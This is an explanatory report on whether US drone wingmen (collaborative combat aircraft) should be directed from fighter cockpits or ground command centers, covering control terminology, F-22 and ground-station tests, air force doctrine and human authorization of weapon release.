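# Controlling Drone Wingmen from the Fighter's Cockpit or from a Command Center

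## What is being controlled, and from where

A drone wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies and fights alongside crewed fighters. The US services call theirs collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), and the US Air Force has ordered two types, the FQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril. Prototype designations start with a Y, as in YFQ-42A. Air forces use the term crewed-uncrewed teaming for missions that crewed and uncrewed aircraft carry out together.

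Drone wingmen fly themselves, but people still give them orders, and air forces must decide who. Under cockpit control, a fighter's pilot or a second crew member in the same aircraft gives the drone its orders in flight. Under command-center control, a controller on the ground gives the orders, from a single site or from one of several linked sites. Control could also pass between the cockpit and the command center during the flight.

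### A jet that comes back

The drones do some of the same jobs as a fighter, including strikes, reconnaissance and jamming, with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. They carry missiles for air combat. A YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, in a test over the Mojave Desert that DefenseScoop covered on December 1 in *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Anduril had held a similar live-fire event in July. The exact price of the aircraft is secret, but Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the air force's fighter purchases, says it meets or beats the goal of a third of an F-35's price, or less than roughly $30 million.

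The military drone most people picture is the MQ-9 Reaper, a slow propeller aircraft that a crew on the ground flies from consoles, usually over a satellite link. The Reaper has an autopilot, so it differs from a drone wingman partly in degree, but its crew can also fly it by hand, which the new drones' controllers are not meant to do. Anduril's Tyler Gavin told an industry forum that the company had deliberately skipped "putting a stick and throttle in a box", as Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) paraphrased him. Controllers send orders that state what they want done, and software works out the flying. One person can then manage several drones, which would be unworkable if each had to be flown by hand.

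Like a drone wingman, a cruise missile flies itself, but it makes only one trip. The air force is also buying cruise missiles in bulk, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) puts the planned purchase of one low-cost family at nearly 28,000 over five years. A drone wingman carries missiles, lands, and flies again, and its job can change in the air, so somebody has to keep making decisions about it for the whole flight.

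### Four things "control" can mean

Flying an aircraft means working the throttle and control surfaces so that it climbs, turns or lands. On a drone wingman, software does this in two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air and takes it from place to place, while mission autonomy handles the tactics. Aerospace America describes a February 2026 test of Anduril's Fury drone in which flight autonomy took the aircraft to the test area. Hivemind, mission software from Shield AI, then took over and ran a series of test tasks, which Anduril's own mission software repeated on the same sortie. Each program controlled the aircraft in the narrowest sense, but none of them determined the purpose of the flight.

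When people argue about cockpits and command centers, most have in mind the job of giving directives. A directive is a high-level order, such as "patrol here", which the drone's software turns into flight commands. Engineers call this supervisory control, where a human sets goals and watches while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise this way without neglecting any.

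Assigning the aircraft to a mission comes earlier and usually happens far from the fight. *Cockpit or Command Center*, a study from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the six-stage cycle that a US staff works through. The commander issues objectives. Planners choose targets, match weapons and numbers of flights to them, and publish a daily air tasking order that tells each unit what to do. The forces then carry it out, and the staff assesses the results. The commander can still redirect aircraft once they are airborne. For drones, this may become the most contested power, because it lets a distant headquarters take away a pilot's wingmen.

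Engagement authority is the power to approve the use of a weapon. It involves judging both that the target is hostile and that the drone may fire on it. This authority is separate from directing the drone, so one person can hold it while someone else does the directing.

### One sortie, several controllers

An invented flight, put together from roles that the air force and CSIS describe, shows how these powers can separate.

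Overnight, planners at a headquarters write a tasking order assigning one drone to fly with two F-22 fighters on a sweep for enemy aircraft. In the morning, a controller at a small ground post beside the runway sends the command to take off. Flight software carries out the takeoff and flies the drone to a meeting point, where the ground controller passes control of it to the lead F-22 pilot. The pilot uses a touchscreen to order the drone to patrol thirty miles ahead. The drone's software sets the heading, speed and spacing.

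Headquarters then learns that enemy fighters are heading for a tanker hundreds of miles away and sends the drone to defend it, while the F-22s continue the sweep at greater risk. (CSIS uses a similar case to explain why a command center might want to bypass the flight leader.) The F-22 pilot will soon be too far away to help, so an officer aboard a radar aircraft near the tanker takes over the directives. The drone's sensors pick up two aircraft, and its software recommends a shot. The officer confirms that they are hostile and authorizes one missile. Afterward the officer sends the drone home, and the ground post takes back control for the landing.

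Nobody flew this drone at any point, but three people gave it directives and a headquarters assigned it twice. The officer in the radar aircraft had engagement authority at the moment of the shot. An hour earlier, the F-22 pilot might have had it, or the commander might have kept it.

### The seats

Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that F-22 pilots will be the first to control American CCAs from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. The F-22 and F-35 have a single seat, so the pilot has to direct the drones while flying the fighter and trying to stay alive. The interface so far has mostly been a touchscreen tablet in the cockpit.

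A two-seat fighter eases that problem. In an F-15E, for example, a weapon systems officer sits behind the pilot and could control the drones while the pilot flies. This is still cockpit control, since the officer is in the same aircraft as the pilot and faces the same danger.

Aircraft such as the E-3 AWACS and the newer E-7 Wedgetail carry a long-range radar and air battle managers, officers who direct many aircraft from the air or from a ground post. These officers see much more of the battle than a fighter pilot does and don't have to fly a fighter at the same time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer* names the E-7 as a possible place from which to control CCAs. The E-7 is airborne like a cockpit but staffed like a command center, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

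The drones can be controlled from two quite different places on the ground. One is a local post close to where they operate or take off. The air force is developing a portable version, the Command and Control Enclave, and tested prototypes in the summer of 2026, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force conducts tests of CCA ground control system prototypes* reports. Photographs show air force and Ohio Air National Guard members working at laptops. The program aims to let "the right operator, with the right permissions," operate the drones over a range of networks, according to a description quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Under that description, the permission is in the software, and the person holding it can sit almost anywhere.

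The other is the air operations center, the headquarters where staff write the tasking order for a whole theater. They have the widest view of the war but the least understanding of any single fight. Someone who favors "ground control" may mean either place, and the arguments for a laptop team at a forward airfield do not necessarily apply to a headquarters a thousand miles back.

CSIS adds another candidate for controlling the drones, the joint terminal attack controller, who travels with ground troops and guides air strikes near them. CSIS suggests that in close support of an army, this controller becomes "a kind of cockpit".

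### From an order to a maneuver

An order takes the same general route whether the controller sits in a cockpit or a command center. The controller selects a directive on a screen and marks a place or a target. Software encodes the choice as a digital message, and a radio transmits it. A fighter can send the message to a nearby drone over a line-of-sight link, a direct radio link with no obstacle or horizon in between. A controller farther away needs a beyond-line-of-sight link, in which a satellite or another aircraft relays the message. Aboard the drone, mission autonomy turns the directive into a plan and flight autonomy flies the plan. The drone sends back reports on its position, its fuel and what its sensors have found.

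Latency is the delay between an event at the drone and the arrival of the controller's response. It includes the controller's thinking time, which can easily be longer than the radio signals' travel time. A delay that would make a stick-and-throttle landing dangerous may make no difference to an order to patrol an area, but it may matter a great deal for an order to fire.

A drone that stops receiving its controller's signals is said to have lost link, and has to rely on what its software already contains. A handover is the transfer of control from one controller to another, as when the ground post in the invented sortie passed the drone to the F-22.

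Two makes of aircraft and several brands of software need a common standard to work together. The US government owns one, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, it lets mission software from any approved vendor run on either airframe.

### Command, control and air force doctrine

Military officers use "control" more strictly than most people do. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), command means being in charge of an organization and answerable for its mission, and control means the power to use forces to carry out that mission. Both belong to commanders. An AWACS crew telling fighters where to go is doing what the publication calls battle management, not control. By that standard, an F-22 pilot who sends a drone on patrol does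 not "control" it either. This report still uses the everyday sense of the word because it is well established in the debate over drone wingmen.

For over 45 years the U.S. Air Force's central principle was "centralized control, decentralized execution". One senior airman decided how to use the aircraft, and crews decided how to carry out their tasks. In 2021 the service changed the wording to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". The Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023) calls this revision quiet but radical. One commander still holds overall responsibility but can now authorize subordinate commanders to plan and run their own operations, so that the force can keep operating if an enemy cuts off or destroys the main headquarters. But as of January 2025 the Air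 Force still described centralized control through the theater's air operations center as the preferred method and used distributed control only under certain conditions.

The doctrine on decentralized execution specifies how much freedom a controller should have, but not where the controller should sit. It partly supports control from the cockpit, because it holds that the people closest to the fight make the best tactical decisions. Its model case is the mission commander, an airman who leads a large formation through a single mission. But it also lists AWACS aircraft and battle control centers among the places that carry out decentralized operations. A battle manager on the ground who acts on a commander's general intent, without asking permission for each step, is also executing in a decentralized way.

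### In the loop and on the loop

Two more terms come up often in the debate. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops at a set point and cannot continue until a person approves. The machine acts by itself when a human is "on the loop", while that person watches and can step in. One drone can work both ways on the same flight, with a human on the loop for navigation and in the loop for weapons.

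That mixture is roughly the American practice so far. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said at the 2026 forum that autonomy can identify threats and recommend attacks, but that operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorize the release of weapons. He traced this rule to a Pentagon directive. Test teams in Florida require the same authorization in their experiments, where the software has to request permission even for a simulated shot.

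The phrases are used loosely, though. CSIS also expects humans to remain "in the loop" on missions against enemy supply lines, where their role is to encode the rules of engagement for drones flying preplanned missions. The term therefore covers both someone who wrote the rules the day before and someone approving a missile launch in real time, even though their chances of catching a mistake are very different.

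### The American program in December 2026

Both American types are in production. The air force awarded the contracts on June 17, 2026, four months early, for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. It expects the drones to enter service around then. In September Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink set a target of at least 500 in service by 2032, and the long-term plan is for about 1,000. If the fleet stood at only 150 at the end of 2030, the air force would need 350 more within about two years. Anduril's new factory in Ohio can build up to 150 a year, so General Atomics would have to supply much of the rest.

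The aircraft are further along than the means of controlling them. The air force, under a policy it calls "software sold separately", has put six companies in a pool for mission autonomy. It is paying three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) to compete and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It hopes to award a contract for the portable ground post at about the same time. The aircraft have had setbacks too. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April, and test flights of the type stopped for roughly six weeks until a software fix was ready.

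At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, said beforehand that the lessons in trust would be as valuable as the technical ones. His technical examples were whether the radio works and "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

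## The case for control from the fighter's cockpit

If the air force keeps to its plan, an F-22 pilot will be the first to command a drone wingman from another aircraft in combat. In a report to Congress in October 2025, it called the F-22 the "threshold platform" for its drone wingmen, meaning the first fighter they must work with. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes the same report, which lists the F-16, the F-35A and two models of the F-15 as an "emerging consideration". A year later, when an F-22 pilot directed one of the new drones in flight, the air force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback".

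People who favor cockpit control want the pilot to be able to change the plan at the last moment, much as a quarterback in American football can change the coach's play after seeing how the defenders have lined up. A headquarters would still decide which drones fly with which fighters and what the mission is for, but the pilot would control the drones throughout the fight.

### Why put the controller in the fight

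One argument for cockpit control is that it saves time. When two jets fly toward each other, each at 600 miles an hour, the distance between them shrinks by 20 miles every minute. Suppose an F-22 pilot sees on radar that an enemy formation has split in two, and wants the drone to follow the half that has turned north. The pilot can give that order at once. A controller on the ground has to receive the same radar picture, interpret it, and perhaps ask what the pilot means to do next. If that takes an extra thirty seconds, the two sides are ten miles closer and the order may no longer make sense.

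The pilot's own intentions matter as much as what the pilot sees. A drone thirty miles ahead of two F-22s is there to support them, for example by searching with its radar while theirs stay off. Where it should fly depends on where the F-22s are about to go, and their pilots know that before anyone else, such as when they decide to turn for home.

The pilot sees sudden changes nearby first, but a radar aircraft or a headquarters will often know about a distant threat well before the pilot does, as the headquarters did with the fighters heading for the tanker in the invented sortie.

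The pilot also shares the danger and has a strong reason to pay attention to the drone, because the pilot may die if it is in the wrong place when the enemy fires. But a frightened pilot may use up a drone that the commander will need tomorrow. The air force seems willing to accept some of these losses. Its report to Congress describes the drones as "risk-tolerant aircraft at a lower price point", and a pilot who could never risk one would get little use out of it.

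A fighter close to its drone can also reach it by direct radio, with no satellite or relay aircraft for an enemy to jam or shoot down. This matters most in a war with China, the one American planners worry about most. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, a study for the Mitchell Institute, warned that China plans to wage "large-scale systems warfare" in the Indo-Pacific. An attacker using this approach targets the networks and headquarters that hold a force together, as well as its aircraft. Two F-22s with a few drones would have sensors, missiles and people who can make decisions, so they could carry on if they lost touch with headquarters. But the commander would have to give them engagement authority in advance. Without it, a formation that lost contact could put its drones in position but couldn't let them shoot.

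Penney's broadest argument was that a drone's value in combat would depend mainly on how well it worked with people, and less on its weapons and sensors. She wanted designers to model that teamwork on how human pilots fly in formation, where each pilot knows what the others will probably do. On this view, the drone is a junior member of the flight and should take orders from the flight's leader.

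The teamwork argument for cockpit control is strongest for drones that fly close to a fighter, where a misunderstanding could cause a collision or spoil an attack. It is weaker for a drone a hundred miles away. Battle managers on radar aircraft work well with pilots they never see, so good teamwork doesn't always require flying in the same formation.

### From the tablet to the drone

In one of the F-22 tests, over Nevada in October 2025, the pilot used a tablet that Lockheed Martin, the builder of the F-22, calls a pilot vehicle interface. According to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*, the tablet works with the fighter's existing mission systems, and its makers can adapt it to other aircraft.

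The tablet communicates through a computer added to the F-22 called GRACE, short for Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and changing its original software is slow because engineers have to show that each change leaves the rest of the jet working. GRACE has an open architecture, so different companies can write programs for it to a common standard. This makes it easier to add new functions to the F-22, including drone control.

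The order then goes out by radio. L3Harris, a defense electronics company, supplied one software-defined radio for the F-22 and another for the drone. Engineers can set up this type of radio to send different kinds of signals without replacing the hardware. The two radios ran a datalink called BANSHEE that connected the aircraft.

General Atomics, which made the drone in that test, calls its approach to the onboard software "skills based" autonomy. A skill is a behavior that engineers have written and tested beforehand, such as flying to a point or holding a patrol. An order specifies a skill and its details, which for a patrol might be the center of the area, the altitude and the direction the enemy will probably come from.

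A pilot can therefore order the drone to do anything it has a skill for. In the F-22 tests, the orders have covered flying to set points, maneuvering, patrolling and going through the steps of an attack on a simulated threat. The pilot can't fly the drone by hand, or order a tactic the engineers didn't foresee except by stringing together existing skills. If the drone does something slightly wrong, the pilot has to correct it with another order or cancel the task.

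Military Times (2026) describes an arrangement in which pilots delegate tactical tasks and keep command authority. If the commander gives the pilot engagement authority, the pilot could also approve the drone's shots.

Even executives at the companies that build these controls doubt that the tablet will last. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, said on a podcast in 2024 that he had flown in a jet with a tablet and found that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone run its weapons and keep track of another aircraft. John Clark, who then led Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said the same year that a touchscreen might be the quickest way to start experimenting but "may not be the end state". The problem was still open in December 2026, when Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior air force acquisition officer, spoke of a "massive cognitive load"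 on operators, Trevithick reports.

### The Nevada and Edwards flights

On October 21, 2025, the pilot of an F-22 in flight directed an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone, through a mock mission over the Nevada Test and Training Range. General Atomics has used the Avenger for years to test new software. Because it has some stealth features and an internal payload bay, the company uses it as a stand-in for the types of drone that the air force has ordered. General Atomics believed the flight was the first of its kind with an F-22, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

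Lockheed Martin (2025) emphasized that the pilot had done this alone in a single-seat aircraft. The flight showed that the whole chain worked, from the tablet to the drone's software. But General Atomics paid for the demonstration, and the pilot took the drone through a set mission profile, so the flight provides little evidence of how a pilot would manage in a fight that didn't go to plan.

An F-22 and an MQ-20 flew together again in February 2026, this time from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Army Recognition reports that the test used government reference autonomy software, a baseline that doesn't tie the air force to one company's product. The tasks were also closer to combat. The drone flew a combat air patrol, holding over an area ready to intercept intruders, then went through an engagement sequence against an airborne threat, with no live missile.

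The cockpit tests, however, used the Avenger, an older drone standing in for the ones the air force would buy. In early 2026, ground control was further along on the new aircraft. Military Times reports that General Atomics's YFQ-42A carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours in its first semi-autonomous mission, using software from Collins Aerospace.

That summer crewed fighters began to fly beside both new types, including an F-35A photographed in July in formation with a YFQ-44. D'Urso (2026) points out in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the fighters in those flights did not control the drones. Anduril said at the time that it had tested cockpit control in simulations, first with the software and then with the hardware, and had also worked on it on the aircraft itself.

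### An F-22 directs a YFQ-44A

The best evidence for cockpit control came in early October 2026. An F-22 pilot issued "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A", according to the air force, which D'Urso quotes. The drone's software interpreted them in real time and carried out maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. This was the first time an F-22 had controlled a drone of a type that the air force has ordered.

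The air force's own testers and engineers took part in the FQ-44 flight, whereas the Nevada flight had been a company demonstration. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) lists only air force organizations as participants, including the 412th Test Wing, a software engineering group, the office that manages the F-22 and a squadron that tests equipment for operational use. Gen. Ken Wilsbach, the service's chief of staff, said the flight "shows the power of crewed-uncrewed teaming".

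It was still an early test. The air force has described the combat tasks only in general terms, and it plans to use the data for software integration and further development. One successful flight shows that a pilot can direct the drone, but not how often the software would misinterpret an order over a hundred flights or how much attention the pilot had to divert from flying the F-22.

Each of the three tests also paired one pilot with one drone. The air force wants each pilot to direct several, which will probably require drones that can coordinate among themselves. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew CCAs in a "multi-ship" formation for the first time and had them use tactics for air combat beyond visual range. If drones can keep their own formation, a pilot might give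 one order to the group instead of ordering each drone separately. An F-22 pilot would still have to show that this works from the cockpit.

None of the three tests included a live missile shot. *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports a missile shot by the YFQ-44A in July, but that was nearly three months before an F-22 pilot first directed one of the drones. Combining the two isn't trivial, because a pilot would have to judge from the drone's reports that a target is hostile, approve the shot and keep flying the F-22, all while the shot still has a good chance of hitting. There is also no public sign that the F-22 tests included serious jamming, although the ability to keep fighting under attack is one of the main reasons for putting control in the cockpit.

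### What the Mitchell Institute asked for in 2022

Penney's study came out about three years before either American prototype flew. She thought the air force was focused on removing people from the drones' control systems and was neglecting how the drones would work with people. Crews were skeptical, and one air force operator told her that the demonstrations were impressive but the drones were "not much farther along than PowerPoint" for use in war. The president of an autonomy company said that anything engineers built would remain a science project if operators didn't trust it.

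She asked the air force to do five things:

1. Build teams around what people and drones each do best.
2. Include operators in development.
3. Make the drones' autonomy dependable.
4. Give crews assured control in fast-changing operations.
5. Keep the workload manageable.

The Air Force has made the most progress in including operators. Its Experimental Operations Unit, part of the command that runs the fighter force, led an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards in April 2026. A U.S. Air Force photo caption describes the effort as "early operator-driven experimentation" to develop tactics. The unit also took part in the October flight with the F-22. This is a change from 2022, when Penney found that operators were largely absent from the process.

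Dependability is harder to judge. To Penney, a dependable drone maneuvers safely near people, shares the crew's priorities and understanding of the battle, and behaves as the crew expects. The software carried out the pilot's orders in the October test, but the drones are still immature. A YFQ-42A crashed in April, and a software fix followed. Pilots will probably need many ordinary flights with the drones, including some where things go wrong, before they know what to expect.

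For assured control, Penney wanted resilient communications, backup plans for when the drone and the crew can't talk, and the freedom to switch between kinds of control during a mission. The tests have met only a small part of this. The F-22 flights have shown that a pilot's orders can reach the drone and that it can act on them, but they haven't shown publicly what happens when the orders don't get through.

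To reduce the pilot's workload, Penney wanted the drone controls built into the fighter's operational flight program, the main software behind its displays and weapons. A tablet that works through an added computer is a step in that direction, but it still gives the pilot another screen to watch. She saw a hopeful precedent in the F-4, a 1960s fighter. Its designers feared that one person couldn't fly it and manage its radar and missiles, so they added a second cockpit. Better design and computing later let the air force build its replacement, the F-15, for a single pilot.

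The same thing could happen with drone wingmen, but the F-15's designers only had to make one aircraft easier to manage. A pilot with drones has to think about several aircraft in different places, and better displays may not help as much with that.

There is less evidence about the right mix of people and drones than about the other demands, because a test with one fighter and one drone can't settle it. Emerald Flag, the December exercise in Florida, is a chance to learn more. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett said in September that it would be the first time the drones joined older and newer fighters in a live offensive mission against enemy air power. Trevithick and Altman also quote him cautioning that "It'll be small".

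### Who gains from this answer

One objection is that many supporters of cockpit control stand to gain from it. Lockheed Martin builds the F-22 and helped to develop the tablet. The air force's 2025 fighter plan made upgrading the F-22 a top priority, partly because of its work with drones, so a successful test also helps to justify spending more on the jet. L3Harris makes the radios. General Atomics paid for the Nevada flight while it was competing with Anduril for the drone contract. The companies also wanted credit for the flight. After General Atomics announced it, Lockheed Martin issued its own statement saying that Skunk Works had "led and orchestrated" the flight.

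The fighter community also has a stake in who controls the drones. If pilots direct them, crewed fighters become more important. If controllers on the ground can direct them just as well, some people will ask why the air force needs so many fighters. Penney flew F-16s and worked in the defense industry before joining the Mitchell Institute, which is part of the Air & Space Forces Association. This doesn't make her arguments wrong, but much of the case for cockpit control comes from people who know and value fighters.

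The makers can reasonably reply that General Atomics has little reason to insist on cockpit control, since it would sell the FQ-42 whoever gave it orders and also makes the Reaper, which crews fly from the ground. The companies also say that the communications in the Nevada test used government-owned standards and that the tablet can work with different hardware, which should make it harder for any of them to lock the air force into its products. Their executives have been frank about how hard it is to use a tablet in a fighter. The Mitchell Institute has a policy against promoting particular companies or their products, and Penney's study was quite critical of the air force's program.

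Those replies work better for General Atomics than for Lockheed Martin, whose fighter becomes more valuable if pilots control drones from the cockpit. The October 2026 test helps answer the charge of company salesmanship, because air force units took part and Anduril supplied the drone. It doesn't answer the worry about the fighter community, because the F-22 program office also took part. The best way to address that worry would be to fly the same mission several times, sometimes with the pilot directing the drones and sometimes with a ground controller, and have someone outside the fighter community compare the results.

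## The case for control from a ground command center

Ground controllers have far more practice at flying drones than fighter pilots do. Ground crews have flown American military drones for about 30 years, and General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports more than 9 million flight hours for the company's Predator family, which includes the Reaper. People on the ground also directed the new drones months before an F-22 pilot did.

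A drone spends much of each flight taking off, traveling, patrolling and coming home. Somebody has to supervise it for all those hours, and doing so would waste a fighter pilot's attention. Supporters of ground control can make this argument and still agree that a pilot in the middle of an air battle understands it better than anyone watching from a distance.

### What a controller gains by staying on the ground

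A controller on the ground doesn't have to fly a fighter or dodge missiles while reading a screen, and has room for more screens. King's *Leading into the future* quotes a Reaper pilot who said most missions mean watching "at least five or six screens of data". That much data can overload anyone, but a controller on the ground can give some of it to a colleague.

An intelligence analyst in the command center can also study an unclear image while the controller watches the drone, and a military lawyer can advise on whether a strike would be legal. A controller whose drone needs little attention can help one whose drone has just found a target. A rested controller takes over at the end of each shift, while an F-22 pilot who is tired still has to fly home.

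A command center's view of the whole theater matters most when drones are in the wrong place. In the invented sortie, headquarters took a drone from two F-22s to defend a tanker hundreds of miles away. A flight leader has little reason to give up drones and may not know that another flight needs them more. CSIS also cites economies of scale, which it says planners shouldn't dismiss "due to the lure of the fighter pilot".

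A drone with a controller on the ground also doesn't have to stay near a crewed aircraft. It could arrive before the fighters, keep patrolling after they leave, or go somewhere too dangerous for a pilot. The December flight from Nevada to Florida gives some idea of the new drones' range. Trevithick and Altman note that neither type can refuel in the air, so all four aircraft covered the 1,785 miles without a tanker. But we can learn little from the flight about control, because crewed chase planes almost certainly went along for safety and the air force hasn't disclosed who controlled the drones.

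No single ground site has all of these advantages, because a laptop team beside the runway lacks the air operations center's wide view. Both also depend on buildings, radios or satellites that an enemy can attack.

### How crews fly the Reaper

The air force calls its traditional way of flying the Reaper "remote split operations" because two crews in different places share each flight. In *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, Clausen describes a typical sortie from when the service also flew the smaller Predator.

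A launch crew near the runway starts the aircraft and takes off by hand, using a line-of-sight link. When the aircraft is high enough, the launch crew hands control to a mission crew in the United States, which flies it over a satellite link. The mission crew flies it for hours, brings it back toward the base, and returns control to the launch crew for the landing. This takes two crews because the satellite link's small delay would make it dangerous to take off or land by hand.

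Several people share the work of operating one Reaper, whereas an F-22 pilot with a drone has to do several jobs at once. The Reaper's mission crew has three members: a pilot who flies the aircraft, a sensor operator who works the cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator who talks to the troops they are supporting and watches for threats. More analysts at another site watch the video. A wing operations center makes sure crews are available and the weather is good enough, while the regional air operations center decides where the aircraft goes and can change its task.

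The air force has been trying to shrink the launch operation at the runway. In *SLR*, Munguia describes a system that lets a distant crew start, taxi, take off and land a Reaper by satellite. The satellite delay matters less because an autopilot does the takeoff and landing, though a human crew still has to watch it for safety. A portable control station near the runway replaces much of the launch crew's equipment. In one exercise, the wing that trains Reaper crews used satellite control for a whole mission for the first time and landed two aircraft in North Dakota, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

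The Reaper's long record shows that people can routinely control armed aircraft from another continent, but it is less encouraging about fighting an enemy with good air defenses. The Congressional Research Service counted 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the Iran war (Scanlon, *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*, 2026). Reapers made up 45 of them, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026). That was about a quarter of the prewar fleet, according to TechRadar's *$1.3 billion lost as 45 US MQ-9 Reaper drones were decimated*. The cost was roughly $29 million per aircraft, close to the most the air force wants to pay for a drone wingman.

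These losses are weak evidence against ground control. The Reaper is slow, and controlling it from a nearby fighter wouldn't have made it faster. The mission crews could also work far from the missiles, which is one of the main advantages of ground control. But Reaper crews gained most of their experience in wars where the enemy had few ways to shoot down aircraft, so the nine million hours count for less in a war with China.

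### A small team with a laptop

Drone wingmen need fewer people on the ground because nobody has to fly them by hand. An Anduril spokesperson told Janes, a defense publisher, that on an early YFQ-44A flight the operator launched the aircraft by pressing a button, then supervised while it flew its route and landed on its own.

Air force officials had wanted something like this for years. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Col. Brandon Baker, who then led planning for remotely piloted aircraft, as saying that having humans physically fly Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot to command a whole fleet. Baker was talking mainly about small drones, but the air force now hopes to do the same with much larger ones.

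The new model does remove a safeguard. Munguia writes that a Reaper crew supervising an automatic takeoff can intervene immediately if something looks unsafe. The controller of a drone wingman has no stick for flying it manually. If the flight software is at fault, controllers on the ground may not be able to save the aircraft, even with a better view.

### The flights of February and April 2026

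For the February flight of the YFQ-42A, General Atomics switched on the drone's Collins Aerospace mission software from a ground console. An operator then sent the drone "various commands" for more than four hours, and the company says the drone carried them out with high accuracy. The software communicated with the aircraft's flight controls through the government's common standard.

A four-hour test is useful because many software and radio link faults don't show up in a ten-minute demonstration. The test also suggests that a person can supervise one of these drones for much of a working shift. But the account comes from the manufacturer, which didn't say how far the operator was from the aircraft or describe any surprises the operator had to handle. An operator with one drone and a prepared test plan has a much easier job than a controller in a war.

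The exercise at Edwards in April came closer to ordinary use. Two months earlier, the commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, had said its tactics were still "a bunch of whiteboard ideas", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. At the time, the air force expected the unit to start working with the drones in the summer, so the exercise was ahead of schedule.

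Air Force airmen ran Anduril's YFQ-44A drone from a rugged laptop at Edwards Air Force Base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. They uploaded a mission plan, told the drone to taxi and take off, and sent it new tasks during the flight. After it landed, they used the same laptop to collect its data and run checks.

The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* quotes Jensen as saying that "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlled the aircraft on every sortie. This matters because the engineers who wrote a drone's software know how to avoid its weak spots, and a system that only they can operate won't be much use at a forward airfield.

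The exercise also tested how little equipment the drone needs. The unit worked from a simulated forward base. According to Anduril, quoted in TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*, the unit launched, recovered and prepared the drone for another flight without relying on a large base's infrastructure. Anduril also said the work took only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training. In a war, the air force wants to spread its aircraft among many small airfields so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once, and a drone that needed a large permanent control station would undermine that plan.

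The exercise is good evidence that a small military team can run one of these drones for about a week, but it doesn't show that the team could do so during a missile attack on the airfield. It took place at Edwards, the air force's main flight-test base, and a photograph shows Anduril technicians working on the drone alongside the airmen. The air force hasn't said how many sorties the unit flew or whether anyone tried to jam the radio.

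A September 2026 helicopter test in Texas examined how to move control between sites on the ground. People more than 20 kilometers from the main test team used a tablet that fits in a pack to take control of an uncrewed Airbus helicopter, send it through several automated maneuvers, and hand control back, according to Seapower's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). Airbus is developing the helicopter to carry supplies for the Marine Corps, so the test has no bearing on air combat. But it supports the idea that controllers at several linked sites could share an aircraft, and that losing one site need not mean losing the drone.

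### The daily plan already comes from a center

Air operations centers already decide where almost every aircraft in a theater goes. An invented attack on a bridge that carries enemy supplies shows what each stage of the six-stage tasking cycle does:

1. The theater commander sets the objectives, and the air commander recommends how much of the available flying should go to each. Cutting supply lines gets a third.
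2. A targeting team ranks the possible targets. The bridge comes near the top, and the theater commander approves the list.
3. Specialists work out what it would take to destroy the bridge. They settle on four drones with bombs and two with jammers.
4. Staff write these flights into the day's air tasking order, along with the special instructions that everyone has to follow.
5. The drones fly the mission. The air commander can still send them somewhere else if a more urgent need comes up.
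6. Analysts check whether the bridge has fallen. If it hasn't, it may go back on the list.

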